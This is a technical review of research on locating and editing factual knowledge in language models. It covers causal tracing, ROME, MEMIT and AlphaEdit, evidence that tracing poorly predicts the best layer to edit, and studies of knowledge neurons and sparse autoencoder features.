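For MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran causal tracing on 501 facts in GPT-J, with and without the MLP layers held at their corrupted values. They chose to edit the range of layers where holding these values made the most difference. For GPT-NeoX, they edited layers 6 to 10. AlphaEdit changes only the update and, as Suresh and Hariharan note, keeps the locating step of the method it modifies. They add that AlphaEdit's guarantee depends on this step, because a projection built for the wrong token or module protects the wrong thing.

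Other researchers reuse published layers. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) ran MEMIT on GPT-J with the published layers, 3 to 8, and took layers 5 to 10 for LLaMA from earlier probe results. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, skipped causal tracing and applied ROME at the default layer in EasyEdit, a toolkit from Zhang and colleagues. Reusing layers is a sensible way to save effort, but the results aren't new evidence that tracing finds the right layer.

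### What the scores miss

The usual tests overstate how well even a single edit works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested the same edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in the usual way and under conditions closer to real use. Under the more realistic conditions, ROME's success rate on the edited prompt fell from 99.6% to 83.6% on CounterFact and from 95.5% to 58.5% on QAEdit, a question-and-answer dataset. On reworded QAEdit questions, it fell from 74.4% to 41.1%.

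The neighbourhood score covers only other subjects, so it also doesn't detect damage to the edited subject. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft in GPT-2 XL, the model described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office.

An edit to one fact should also change the facts it implies. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Portland, the model should also place it in Oregon and stop counting it among Seattle's landmarks. ROME doesn't make the second change. A prompt that starts from Seattle produces a different key, and an edit barely affects keys that overlap little with the edited one. This protects neighbouring facts, but it also preserves the outdated statement about Seattle. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. MEMIT has the same limit, so "Tim Cook is CEO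 of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

An edit sometimes also changes other facts about the subject that follow from the new value, because later layers process that value as they would any other. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island was near Loch Lomond. But after an edit that made Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents were from Frankfurt and that he was born and raised in Hanover.

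CounterFact's consistency score is weak evidence of whether an edited model makes correct inferences from the new fact. The model writes a passage about the edited subject, and the score compares its vocabulary with Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property. The score has also proved hard to reproduce. Fang and colleagues reported that AlphaEdit raised it from 24.1 to 32.4 in LLaMA 3. Suresh and Hariharan got 3.55 before editing and 3.44 after, and could not explain the discrepancy. The two teams probably computed the score differently, since their results differ even for the unedited model, but Suresh and Hariharan still found no gain from editing.

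The damage in the two-dimensional example builds up quickly when real models are edited repeatedly. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) applied ROME to GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. By the 25th edit, its scores for retaining earlier edits and for leaving unrelated facts unchanged had both dropped to zero. MEMIT kept both scores at 100% on GPT-J in the same test, but it declines over longer runs. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT's neighbourhood score fell steadily over 2,000 single edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) applied 20,877 edits and found that scores on general language tasks dropped to near zero under both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, typically within the first 4,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits and in decline after about 5,000.

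Some of the collapse after many edits comes from how successive updates add up, not from the choice of layer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* compared editors that only constrain each update based on earlier ones with editors whose cumulative result matches a single joint edit of all the facts so far. The first kind could still deteriorate after thousands of edits, while the second kept its accuracy on a sentiment task through 10,000. Collapse after many edits is therefore poor evidence that the editor picked the wrong layer.

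The usual scores don't reliably reveal a collapse either. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested edited models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. After 1,000 edits, a Qwen model scored 27.5% with AlphaEdit and 60.5% with MEMIT, while a Mistral model scored 24.3% with MEMIT. The MEMIT runs estimated the covariance of keys from fewer samples than the published setting, which may have worsened the damage. Throughout these runs, the rewrite score stayed at 100% and the neighbourhood score looked normal.

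## Does tracing show which layer to edit?

ROME's equations work at any layer, so the only way to check whether tracing picked a good one is to edit at other layers and compare. Meng and colleagues compared each layer's average tracing effect with its average editing score. But these averages can agree even when tracing is useless for individual facts. Suppose the tracing effect peaks at layer 4 for one fact and at layer 20 for another, but both facts are easiest to edit at layer 6. Anyone who followed the trace would pick a worse layer both times. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact.

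### The comparison on 652 facts

They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and about a tenth of the CounterFact records. They kept only the 652 facts (32.6% of those records) that GPT-J knew, meaning that the right answer appeared within the first 36 tokens of its continuation. To measure a layer's tracing effect for each fact, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and took the largest fractional effect at any token. They then edited each fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. Layer 6 is ROME's default for GPT-J.

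Their rewrite score is more demanding than the usual one, which only checks whether the new answer has become likelier than the old. It measures how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises "Portland" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

Hase and colleagues found that edits at layer 6 worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects at that layer, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. If tracing were a guide to editing, these correlations should be clearly positive.

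They also ran regressions to see how well the tracing effect and the choice of layer predict the rewrite score. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in scores that a predictor accounts for. Suppose two edits at layer 6 score 1.0 and 0.8, and two at layer 28 score 0.2 and 0. If we guess the overall average of 0.5 for all four, the squared errors add up to 0.68. If we instead guess each layer's own average, 0.9 for layer 6 and 0.1 for layer 28, they add up to 0.04. That is 94% less, so R² is 0.94. A predictor that does no better than the overall average has an R² of 0.

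In the real data, R² was 0.947 for the layer ROME edited, 0.016 for the tracing effect and 0.948 for both together. Adding the tracing effect to the layer explained another 0.1% of the variance. The combined regression fitted a separate line for each layer, so it could have picked up a relationship that existed at only some layers.

### Edits that resemble tracing

One possible reason for this result is that editing and tracing do different things. Tracing brings back the old answer after noise has damaged the subject, whereas ROME installs a new answer on a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore defined five editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. For a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, they are:

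- **Error Injection**, the standard problem, raises the probability of a false answer, "Sweden".
- **Tracing Reversal** raises the probability of whatever the model answered when noise had damaged the subject.
- **Fact Erasure** lowers the probability of "Spain".
- **Fact Amplification** raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- **Fact Forcing** raises the probability of "Spain" on a prompt with a noised subject. It has the same input and the same target as tracing.

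They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and fine-tuning of one layer or five adjacent layers with capped weight changes. The five-layer editors can change exactly the layers that tracing restored.

The table gives the percentage of variance in rewrite scores that the layer explains alone, then the percentage that the layer and the tracing effect explain together.

| Problem | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
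|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 94.7 → 94.8 | 67.7 → 67.8 | 75.6 → 75.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4 → 31.0 | 21.2 → 21.8 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7 → 85.8 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 64.3 → 64.6 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0 → 88.0 | 90.5 → 90.6 | 38.3 → 39.3 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2 → 42.5 | 34.5 → 35.4 | 69.7 → 72.4 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

The largest gain is 3.2 percentage points, for Fact Forcing with five-layer fine-tuning. It is statistically significant, but each regression includes several thousand edits, so even tiny effects reach significance. Hase and colleagues add that even in this case, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to answer questions about a garbled subject.

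Fact Erasure matters more in practice. Tracing added at most 0.3 points on the 489 facts whose probability was high enough to reduce, even though removing a fact might seem to depend on finding it in a way that overwriting does not. But Fact Erasure only lowers the probability of one answer, which is suppression in the sense used for unlearning. A separate test is needed to show whether unlearning removes facts more lastingly when it is confined to located weights.

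Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis in many other ways. Tracing added at most 2.7 points when they replaced the rewrite score with the paraphrase score, the neighbourhood score or the average of all three. They got similar results with a tracing window of ten layers, with Meng and colleagues' original unscaled measures, with a dataset of ordinary questions called ZSRE, and with GPT-2 XL on the two problems they tried there. Using the tracing effect at the last subject token alone, which is where ROME edits, gave no positive correlation at any layer. Locating facts by setting MLP outputs to zero in a clean run did not help either. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should have been most useful, it raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929.

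### How much was there to explain?

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. If nearly every edit succeeds, no measurement can predict which ones will do better, so we can learn little about tracing from a near-zero correlation.

Given this ceiling, the 0.947 may mostly reflect ROME's failure at the last layer. ROME has to fail there regardless of where facts are stored, because it changes a layer's output at the last subject token, and after layer 28 no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The published figures fit this explanation. If eight layers averaged 0.98 and the last scored zero, then with the reported prediction error of 0.073, the layer would explain 94.7% of the variance. So for ROME's rewrite score, the finding that the layer matters far more than the tracing effect may mean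 little more than that edits to the last layer fail.

The objection is much weaker for the other editors and scores. In Error Injection, the layer left 24% of the variance unexplained for one-layer fine-tuning and 32% for MEMIT, and tracing accounted for only 0.2 and 0.1 points of it. ROME's paraphrase scores also varied a good deal. The layer explained 27.9% of their variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. For ROME's neighbourhood scores, the layer explained 1.1% and both together 1.5%. In all these cases, tracing explained very little of the variance that the layer left unexplained. The neighbourhood result also suggests that the choice of layer, which strongly affects whether an edit takes hold, is almost no help in predicting which neighbouring facts the edit will damage.

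R² also doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. In Hase and colleagues' plots, ROME's average over the three scores was somewhat lower at most layers for facts with larger tracing effects. Some of the variance that tracing explains may therefore come from larger tracing effects going with worse edits.

Two weaknesses remain in the study by Hase and colleagues. They tuned each editor's settings for GPT-J at layer 6 and used them at every layer, which may have favoured layer 6. Their localization scores also all used noise or zeros and measured probabilities, and Zhang and Nanda later showed that swapping subjects and measuring logits can give quite different maps. A poor measurement weakens any correlation, so a better form of tracing might predict editing better. The results still apply to the form of tracing that ROME and MEMIT used to choose their layers.

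### What tracing did help to choose

Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose the layer, the token position and the type of module to edit. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP outputs at the last subject token, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. But they caution that this evidence also consists of averages, and that a fact-by-fact regression would be a stronger test.

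Park and Jo tested edits at several token positions in masked diffusion models. In one derived from LLaMA 2, MEMIT succeeded on 96% of edits at the last subject token, 65% at the first, 33% just after the subject and none at the final position. Edits outside the subject do worse because a key taken from there identifies the subject poorly. Within the subject, the token with the strongest tracing effect wasn't always the best one to edit. In a small diffusion model derived from GPT-2, the effect was strongest at the first subject token, but edits succeeded more often at the last (91% against 62%).

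The choice to edit MLP layers rather than attention layers rested less on tracing than on editing experiments. Tracing narrowed the search, but both kinds of module can show large tracing effects. Those experiments showed that the MLP weights were the better ones to change.

### Why the "wrong" layer works

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing can show where a fact travels through a model but is a poor guide to which layer to edit. An edit can change the fact at many layers, including some that tracing does not link to it.

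To explain why ROME succeeds at layers where tracing finds little, they suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override what five or ten other layers add to the residual stream, whether before or after it. This fits how ROME computes its new value, which only has to outweigh the old fact, wherever that came from. Even edits at layer 25, which has only three attention layers after it, had an average rewrite score above 96%.

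Hase and colleagues consider their own hypothesis surprising, and they left it for others to test. Rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so later layers evidently depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, and it ought to matter where a fact enters the stream. Optimization may explain why edits work at many layers even so. ROME optimizes a value to work with the specific layers that follow, whereas a transplanted layer is not adjusted to its new position. If so, the wide range of editable layers reflects how the editor works more than where training could have put the fact.

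### One layer for every fact

Locate-then-edit methods usually choose one layer, or one range of layers, for the whole model. The fact-by-fact regressions provide little evidence about this choice, because average tracing effects could still identify a good region of a network even if individual traces are useless. A comparison of averages has only one data point per layer.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested how much choosing a layer for each fact could improve editing. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B with R-ROME, a variant of ROME. For each fact, they tried every layer and kept the best result, then compared these results with those from the single layer that worked best across the whole dataset. They measured rewrite accuracy, the share of tokens in the new answer that the edited model predicts correctly.

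On CounterFact, choosing the best layer for each fact would have gained only 1.3 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and less than 0.1 in the other two models. The largest possible gains were on WikiBio, a set of longer biographical statements, at 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma 3. So the ceiling in Hase's experiment was not unique to GPT-J, and CounterFact is a poor dataset for showing the benefits of choosing a layer for each fact.

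Datta and colleagues also used tracing to choose one layer per model, based on about 10% of each dataset, and tested it on the rest:

| Model and dataset | Layer chosen by tracing | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 94.2% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 68.9% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 3, WikiBio | 68.2% | 85.4% |

Datta and colleagues picked the best single layer from the test results, which gives it an advantage. That can hardly explain gaps of 14 and 17 points, since in both models the layer that was best on the small sample did just as well on WikiBio. Trying every layer on a few facts, the simplest alternative to tracing, would therefore have found a much better layer in these two cases. This search takes more computing time, but tracing is slow too, and its running time on WikiBio in GPT-2 XL was close to that of the full search.

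They propose a faster method that uses gradients. A gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on an answer. For each layer, they compute one gradient for the old answer and one for the new, multiply the two element by element and add up the products. The layer with the largest total over the sample is the one they edit. On GPT-2 XL, this layer beat the traced one on their combined score in nearly every comparison, but by only 1.9% on average. On WikiBio in GPT-2 XL it reached 74.8%, well short of the best layer. Because the calculation includes the new answer, it's closer to predicting which layer can be edited successfully than to locating the stored fact.

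The best layer also depends on the goal of the edit, so no map with a single peak could identify the best layer for every goal. In Gemma 3 on CounterFact, accuracy on rewordings was highest for edits at layer 40, while edits at layer 0, the first, best preserved unrelated facts. In GPT-2 XL, edits at the last layer preserved unrelated facts best, probably because they change very little. Hase and colleagues found a similar conflict in GPT-J. Edits at later layers usually did less to disrupt the model's general description of the subject, although the other scores showed the opposite trend.

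### Results on newer models

Hase and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for models larger than GPT-J. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of their fact-by-fact regression on a larger or newer model. Datta and colleagues cite a follow-up as further support, but it is Hase's own 2024 doctoral thesis, not an independent replication. Several later studies are relevant to parts of the question.

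Park and Jo moved a window of four layers through two diffusion language models and made 500 edits with MEMIT at each position. They then checked whether the windows with the largest average tracing effects were also the ones where edits worked best on average. In LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that started from Qwen 2.5's weights, the correlation was only 0.33, because the tracing effect faded after the early-to-middle layers while edits remained effective in later layers.

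Two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on disabling MLP layers, agreed with tracing in both models, with correlations of at least 0.90, so an error in tracing doesn't explain the weak result for Dream. Several methods can agree on where recall takes place and still be a poor guide to where edits work. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them all. The best windows were layers 1–4 in LLaMA 3, 7–10 in Qwen 2.5 and 4–7 in both diffusion models.

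In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) traced 1,207 facts in GPT-2-style models by adding noise to the words for the relation, such as "is in the city of", instead of the subject. The effects moved to higher MLP layers and to middle and upper attention layers. They also edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J through the relation and through the entity. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits through the relation succeeded 99.99% of the time on tests of relation knowledge but only 27.9% of the time on tests of entity knowledge. Edits through the entity carried over much better, succeeding 99.9% of the time on entity tests and 96.1% on relation tests.

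Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately, but a more modest explanation also fits their results. Restoring a state can only repair what the noise damaged, so noise on different words should produce different maps even if the model keeps the whole fact in one place. The edits may not carry over to a test that produces a different key. The experiment shows that corrupting the subject gives only one view of how a model recalls a fact. Wei and colleagues didn't compare edits across layers, so their results don't show which layer is best to edit.

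### Where localization seems to help

Datta and colleagues report that choosing layers by tracing worked better than choosing them at random. But random choice can come close to a more deliberate method. On ZSRE in LLaMA 2, three random layers averaged 95.8% rewrite accuracy, compared with 96.3% for the layer that the gradient method chose.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a modest benefit from tracing in Gemma 3, using an editor controlled by a separate trained network. Compared with editing the last three layers, editing layers chosen by tracing raised success on the edited examples from 94.8% to 95.2% and a more detailed measure of generalization from 70.9 to 75.0. The corresponding measure of side effects worsened, from 19.8 to 17.4. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, and the comparison didn't include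 a fixed set of middle layers. Choosing layers separately for each input scored highest on the detailed generalization measure, at 76.3, but did worse than tracing on ordinary rewordings. This result somewhat supports choosing where to edit case by case, though the kind of model and the editor differ from Hase's.

Researchers have also combined localization with editing in image generators. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), by Basu, Zhao and colleagues, was an early example. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) continued the approach, and one intended use was handling requests to remove an artist's style. Localization may be easier in these systems because a text-to-image model usually has one network that reads the prompt and another that produces the picture. Choosing between two such different parts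 is a coarser choice than choosing between layers 6 and 9 of the same network. Tracing also did better at the coarser choices in language models. Even so, only a comparison with the same edit at other sites could show that localization helped.

Many developers of editing methods still choose layers by tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in earlier layers, and specific instances in middle layers, so the method edits one group of layers for formulas and descriptions and another for instances. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 prompts in each of the base and instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B, of which 62 and 58 were usable. It chose the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect, which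 were layers 2–7 in the base version and 3–8 in the instruction-following version. For the instruction-following version of the closely related LLaMA 3, Park and Jo had found by direct trial that edits worked best at layers 1–4, which overlap with *Moir*'s range only at layers 3 and 4. The models, editors and window sizes differ, so this doesn't show that *Moir* chose badly, but testing edits in neighbouring windows would have been a simple way to check.

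## Are there neurons that store single facts?

One MLP layer in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons, so even a perfect method for choosing the layer would not identify which neurons a fact depends on. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact, and they tried to edit facts by changing only these "knowledge neurons". They worked with BERT-base, a 2018 model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT reads a whole sentence at once and fills in a blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___".

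### Scoring one neuron

Dai and colleagues wanted to measure how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the right answer. An obvious measure is the gradient, the rate at which the probability rises with the neuron's activation. But once the model is nearly certain, the gradient is small even for a neuron that helped to make it certain. Integrated gradients, a general attribution method, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over all activations from zero up to the actual one. Let a be the neuron's activation on the prompt, and let P(z) be the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets that activation to z. Then

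score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt ≈ (a/m) × [P′(a/m) + P′(2a/m) + … + P′(a)]

Dai and colleagues used m = 20 steps.

In the invented Space Needle network, neuron B has an activation of 1 and adds 2 points to "Seattle". Neuron C adds another 2, and "Portland" has 1 point. If these are the only possible answers, the softmax function gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.953. With four steps, the gradients at activations of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 0.298, 0.210, 0.140 and 0.090, so the score is their average, 0.185. Using only the gradient at the actual activation would give a score of 0.090. With 20 steps the score is 0.214, and the exact integral is 0.222.

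Switching B off lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.953 to 0.731. This drop of 0.222 must equal B's score, because integrating a slope gives the total change. The published formula therefore estimates the effect of switching off one neuron while the others stay unchanged. It understates the contribution of neurons that can substitute for each other. B and C each score 0.222, but switching off both lowers the probability by 0.684.

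### From scores to a set of neurons

A neuron can score highly on one prompt because it responds to the grammar or to a particular word. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used ParaRel, a dataset that words each fact in several ways. They used 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 wordings per relation. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons selected for a large enough share of the wordings, with the threshold initially set at 70%.

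They adjusted this share for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The overall average was 4.13. Because the procedure was set up to produce a small number, this result is not evidence that each fact is stored in only a few neurons.

With Dai and colleagues' method, two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When they chose the most active neurons instead, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. Their method therefore finds more specific neurons, but a fact still shares, on average, about 30% of its neurons with another fact that has the same relation.

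### Changing the neurons

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The same changes to the most active neurons lowered it by 1.47% and 1.27%, respectively. Dai and colleagues chose the knowledge neurons using a score that estimates the effect of switching a neuron off, so the suppression result follows partly from the selection method. The drop is also modest. A probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the right answer may well still rank first.

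Dai and colleagues also ran a more independent check on text from the web. In passages that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, with the object blanked out, the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485. In passages chosen only for the subject, with random words blanked out, the average was 0.019. The missing word in the second group was usually not the answer, so the neurons might respond whenever the missing word is "Dublin", whether or not the passage concerns capitals. Some examples suggest that they are more selective. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an activation of 6.36 for a sentence that called Dublin the capital and 1.27 for one that called it an iconic destination. But the published examples cover only three facts.

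To update a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the value vector of each of its neurons, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. Changing the same number of random neurons never achieved this. This comparison is weak because most random neurons are probably close to inactive on the prompt, so changing their values would have almost no effect. Other active neurons would have been a fairer control, since editing even one like neuron A in the Space Needle network can change the answer.

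The erasure experiment removed relations rather than single facts. For each of four relations that often involve personal information, Dai and colleagues zeroed the values of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among that relation's facts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between and is higher when it predicts worse.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Change | Change on other relations |
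|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The damage fell mostly on the intended relation, which is good evidence that some neurons matter more for one kind of fact than for others. But "erased" is too strong, at least for citizenship, where the model's uncertainty rose from the equivalent of choosing among about 28 words to choosing among about 38.

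### Neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, they found one neuron for plural and another for singular. The procedure identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and for none with "this" or "that".

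Switching it off also affected words not used in the search. Plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" became less likely, and most singular ones became more likely. Like the neurons for facts, those for grammar were mostly in the top layers, and they were about as consistent across prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the attribution patterns ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 for the tasks on determiners and nouns, and from 0.21 to 0.87 for the factual relations.

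The interventions shifted probabilities but rarely changed the answer. Across the four versions of the task that Niu and colleagues report, the largest drop in BERT's accuracy at choosing the right determiner was from 100% to 94.8%. They also cite earlier tests of knowledge-neuron editing on facts, in which the success rate ranged from 1.66% for GPT-J to 47.86% for T5-XL, both on CounterFact.

The plural neuron didn't quite follow the grammatical rule either. Switching it off made "scattered" less likely, although the word can also go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" appears more often with plural nouns, and Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together.

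### Token patterns or knowledge

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Such a pattern makes certain words more likely after certain other words. It may match a fact or a grammatical rule, but it won't necessarily hold when the same thing is worded differently.

They also tested ROME, which changes a whole weight matrix instead of a few neurons. In GPT-2 XL and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, its edits succeeded on at least 96% of the edited statements but did much worse on two further tests:

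- **Symmetry.** After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".
- **Synonyms.** After an edit that sent people with a toothache to a lawyer, GPT-2 XL still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist.

In the usual account of factual recall, MLP layers act first and attention copies their result. Causal tracing of subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 XL found the strongest effects in the opposite order, with attention at around layer 25 and MLPs at layers 30–35.

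Defenders of knowledge neurons could reply that a network that stores patterns of grammar in its MLP layers can store facts there too, so finding grammar neurons doesn't rule out neurons for facts. The failed edits may only mean that ROME changed one of several records, since the model may hold a separate one for each direction of a fact or for each synonym. The symmetry test also requires more than the edit implies, since an edit passes only if the model now prefers "Canada" to "Italy" as the country whose capital is Rome. "The capital of Canada is Rome" doesn't imply that Rome is no longer the capital of Italy. The synonym test is fairer, because anyone who believes that lawyers treat toothache should believe the same about tooth pain.

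Some of the dispute is over what "knowledge" means. Dai and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it fills in the blank correctly, and in that sense the neurons they identified do contribute to what BERT knows. Niu and colleagues count it as knowing the fact only if it still answers correctly when the wording changes. Model editing has to change knowledge in this second sense, and the evidence that single neurons store it is poor.

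### Neurons that stand in for each other

Switching off one or two neurons might also do little because others can do the same job. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for such groups in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. They call them degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can serve the same function. A group qualifies if it meets two conditions:

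- Suppressing only some of its neurons lowers the probability of the right answer by no more than a low threshold.
- Suppressing all of them lowers it by more than a high threshold.

Ten knowledge neurons for a single fact can form 1,023 different groups, and each extra neuron roughly doubles that number. Chen and colleagues therefore tested only pairs, of which ten neurons form 45. They first suppressed each neuron alone and kept those that made little difference. They then suppressed these neurons two at a time and recorded the pairs that caused a large drop. They stress that such neurons are not redundant, because each may also serve other facts, and deleting one could damage those even if the original fact survives.

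These pairs are a problem for any method that tests neurons one at a time, and especially for erasure, because the fact remains until both neurons are removed. But they don't show that the network stores two complete copies of a fact. In the Space Needle network, switching off B and C together lowers the probability over three times as much as switching off either one. This happens only because the softmax function flattens out when a probability is close to 1. It doesn't require self-repair, since C behaves the same whether B is on or off. Because the search covers only pairs, it also misses any fact that depends on three or more interchangeable neurons.

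### Different wordings, different neurons

When Dai and colleagues filtered out neurons that did not recur across wordings, they assumed that every wording of a fact relies on the same neurons and that the rest are noise. The team behind the work on degenerate neurons tested this assumption in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, located neurons separately for each wording in ParaRel and calculated a consistency score for each fact:

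consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for at least one)

Suppose three wordings lead to the neurons {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g, h}. Only one of the eight neurons recurs, so the score is 0.125. The measure is lenient because a neuron counts as consistent even if it appears for only two of nine wordings.

Chen and colleagues classified a fact as inconsistent if its score was below a fixed threshold. They used three localization methods, all based on integrated gradients, and counted the facts that all three classified as inconsistent. These facts made up 42% of the total in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA 2 and 77% in LLaMA 3. With a threshold chosen by an algorithm to best separate consistent and inconsistent facts, the shares were 53%, 70% and 70%.

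These percentages depend on where the threshold lies, but the scores are low everywhere. With the fixed threshold in LLaMA 3, the inconsistent facts averaged 0.03 and the consistent ones only 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the method. So even for the facts that supposedly fit the original assumption, more than 80% of the neurons appeared for only one wording.

Low overlap could mean that the attribution methods are noisy, and using three related methods doesn't rule this out. An erasure experiment offers some separate evidence. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording, then tested the model on that wording and on others. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA 3, erasure scored 0.34 on the original wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. The located neurons therefore affected the prompts they came from, and the consistency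 score helped predict whether the effect would extend to other wordings.

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for all wordings at once raised the score on the other wordings from 0.04 to 0.40. But the score for preserving unrelated facts fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity rose by 105%, compared with 5% when only one wording's neurons were erased. Deleting that many neurons anywhere would probably cause some of this damage.

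Chen and colleagues propose replacing the original assumption with "query localization", the view that neurons correspond to a particular way of asking for a fact and that attention determines which of them become active. An editing method that accounts for consistency did 8% and 9% better than two baselines at erasing facts in LLaMA 3.

Their results don't exclude a shared store earlier in the network. Dai's method covers only neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, and most of those it finds are in the top layers. Causal tracing points to earlier layers, at the last token of the subject. A model could retrieve the city there in the same way for every wording, then express it through late neurons that vary with the wording.

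### Features in place of neurons

Because of superposition, neurons may also be the wrong unit to search. Researchers try to recover the underlying features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction usually involves many neurons.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared such features with knowledge neurons in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They removed the features most active for a fact, rebuilt the activation vector from the rest, and put it back into the model. Removing features from the residual stream after the MLP layer lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as suppressing knowledge neurons did. Removing a single feature lowered it by about 60%, three times as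 much as suppressing a single neuron.

The comparison favours features in two ways. The residual stream contains the output of the current layer and all earlier ones, so a feature there can draw on far more of the network than one neuron can. A rebuilt vector also never matches the original perfectly, so some of the lost probability may come from the rebuilding itself. The first problem matters less for features taken from the MLP activations, which had nearly as large an effect as those from the residual stream.

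Chen and colleagues also tested whether features are more specific than neurons. They chose five relations and varied the share of facts with those relations in the input from 0% to 100%. The matching features were almost inactive at 0% and grew steadily more active as the share rose, whereas the matching neurons were active even at 0%. This shows that features can be specific to a group of relations, but not that any feature is specific to one fact. They avoided testing single facts because each activates so few features that they might look separate by chance.

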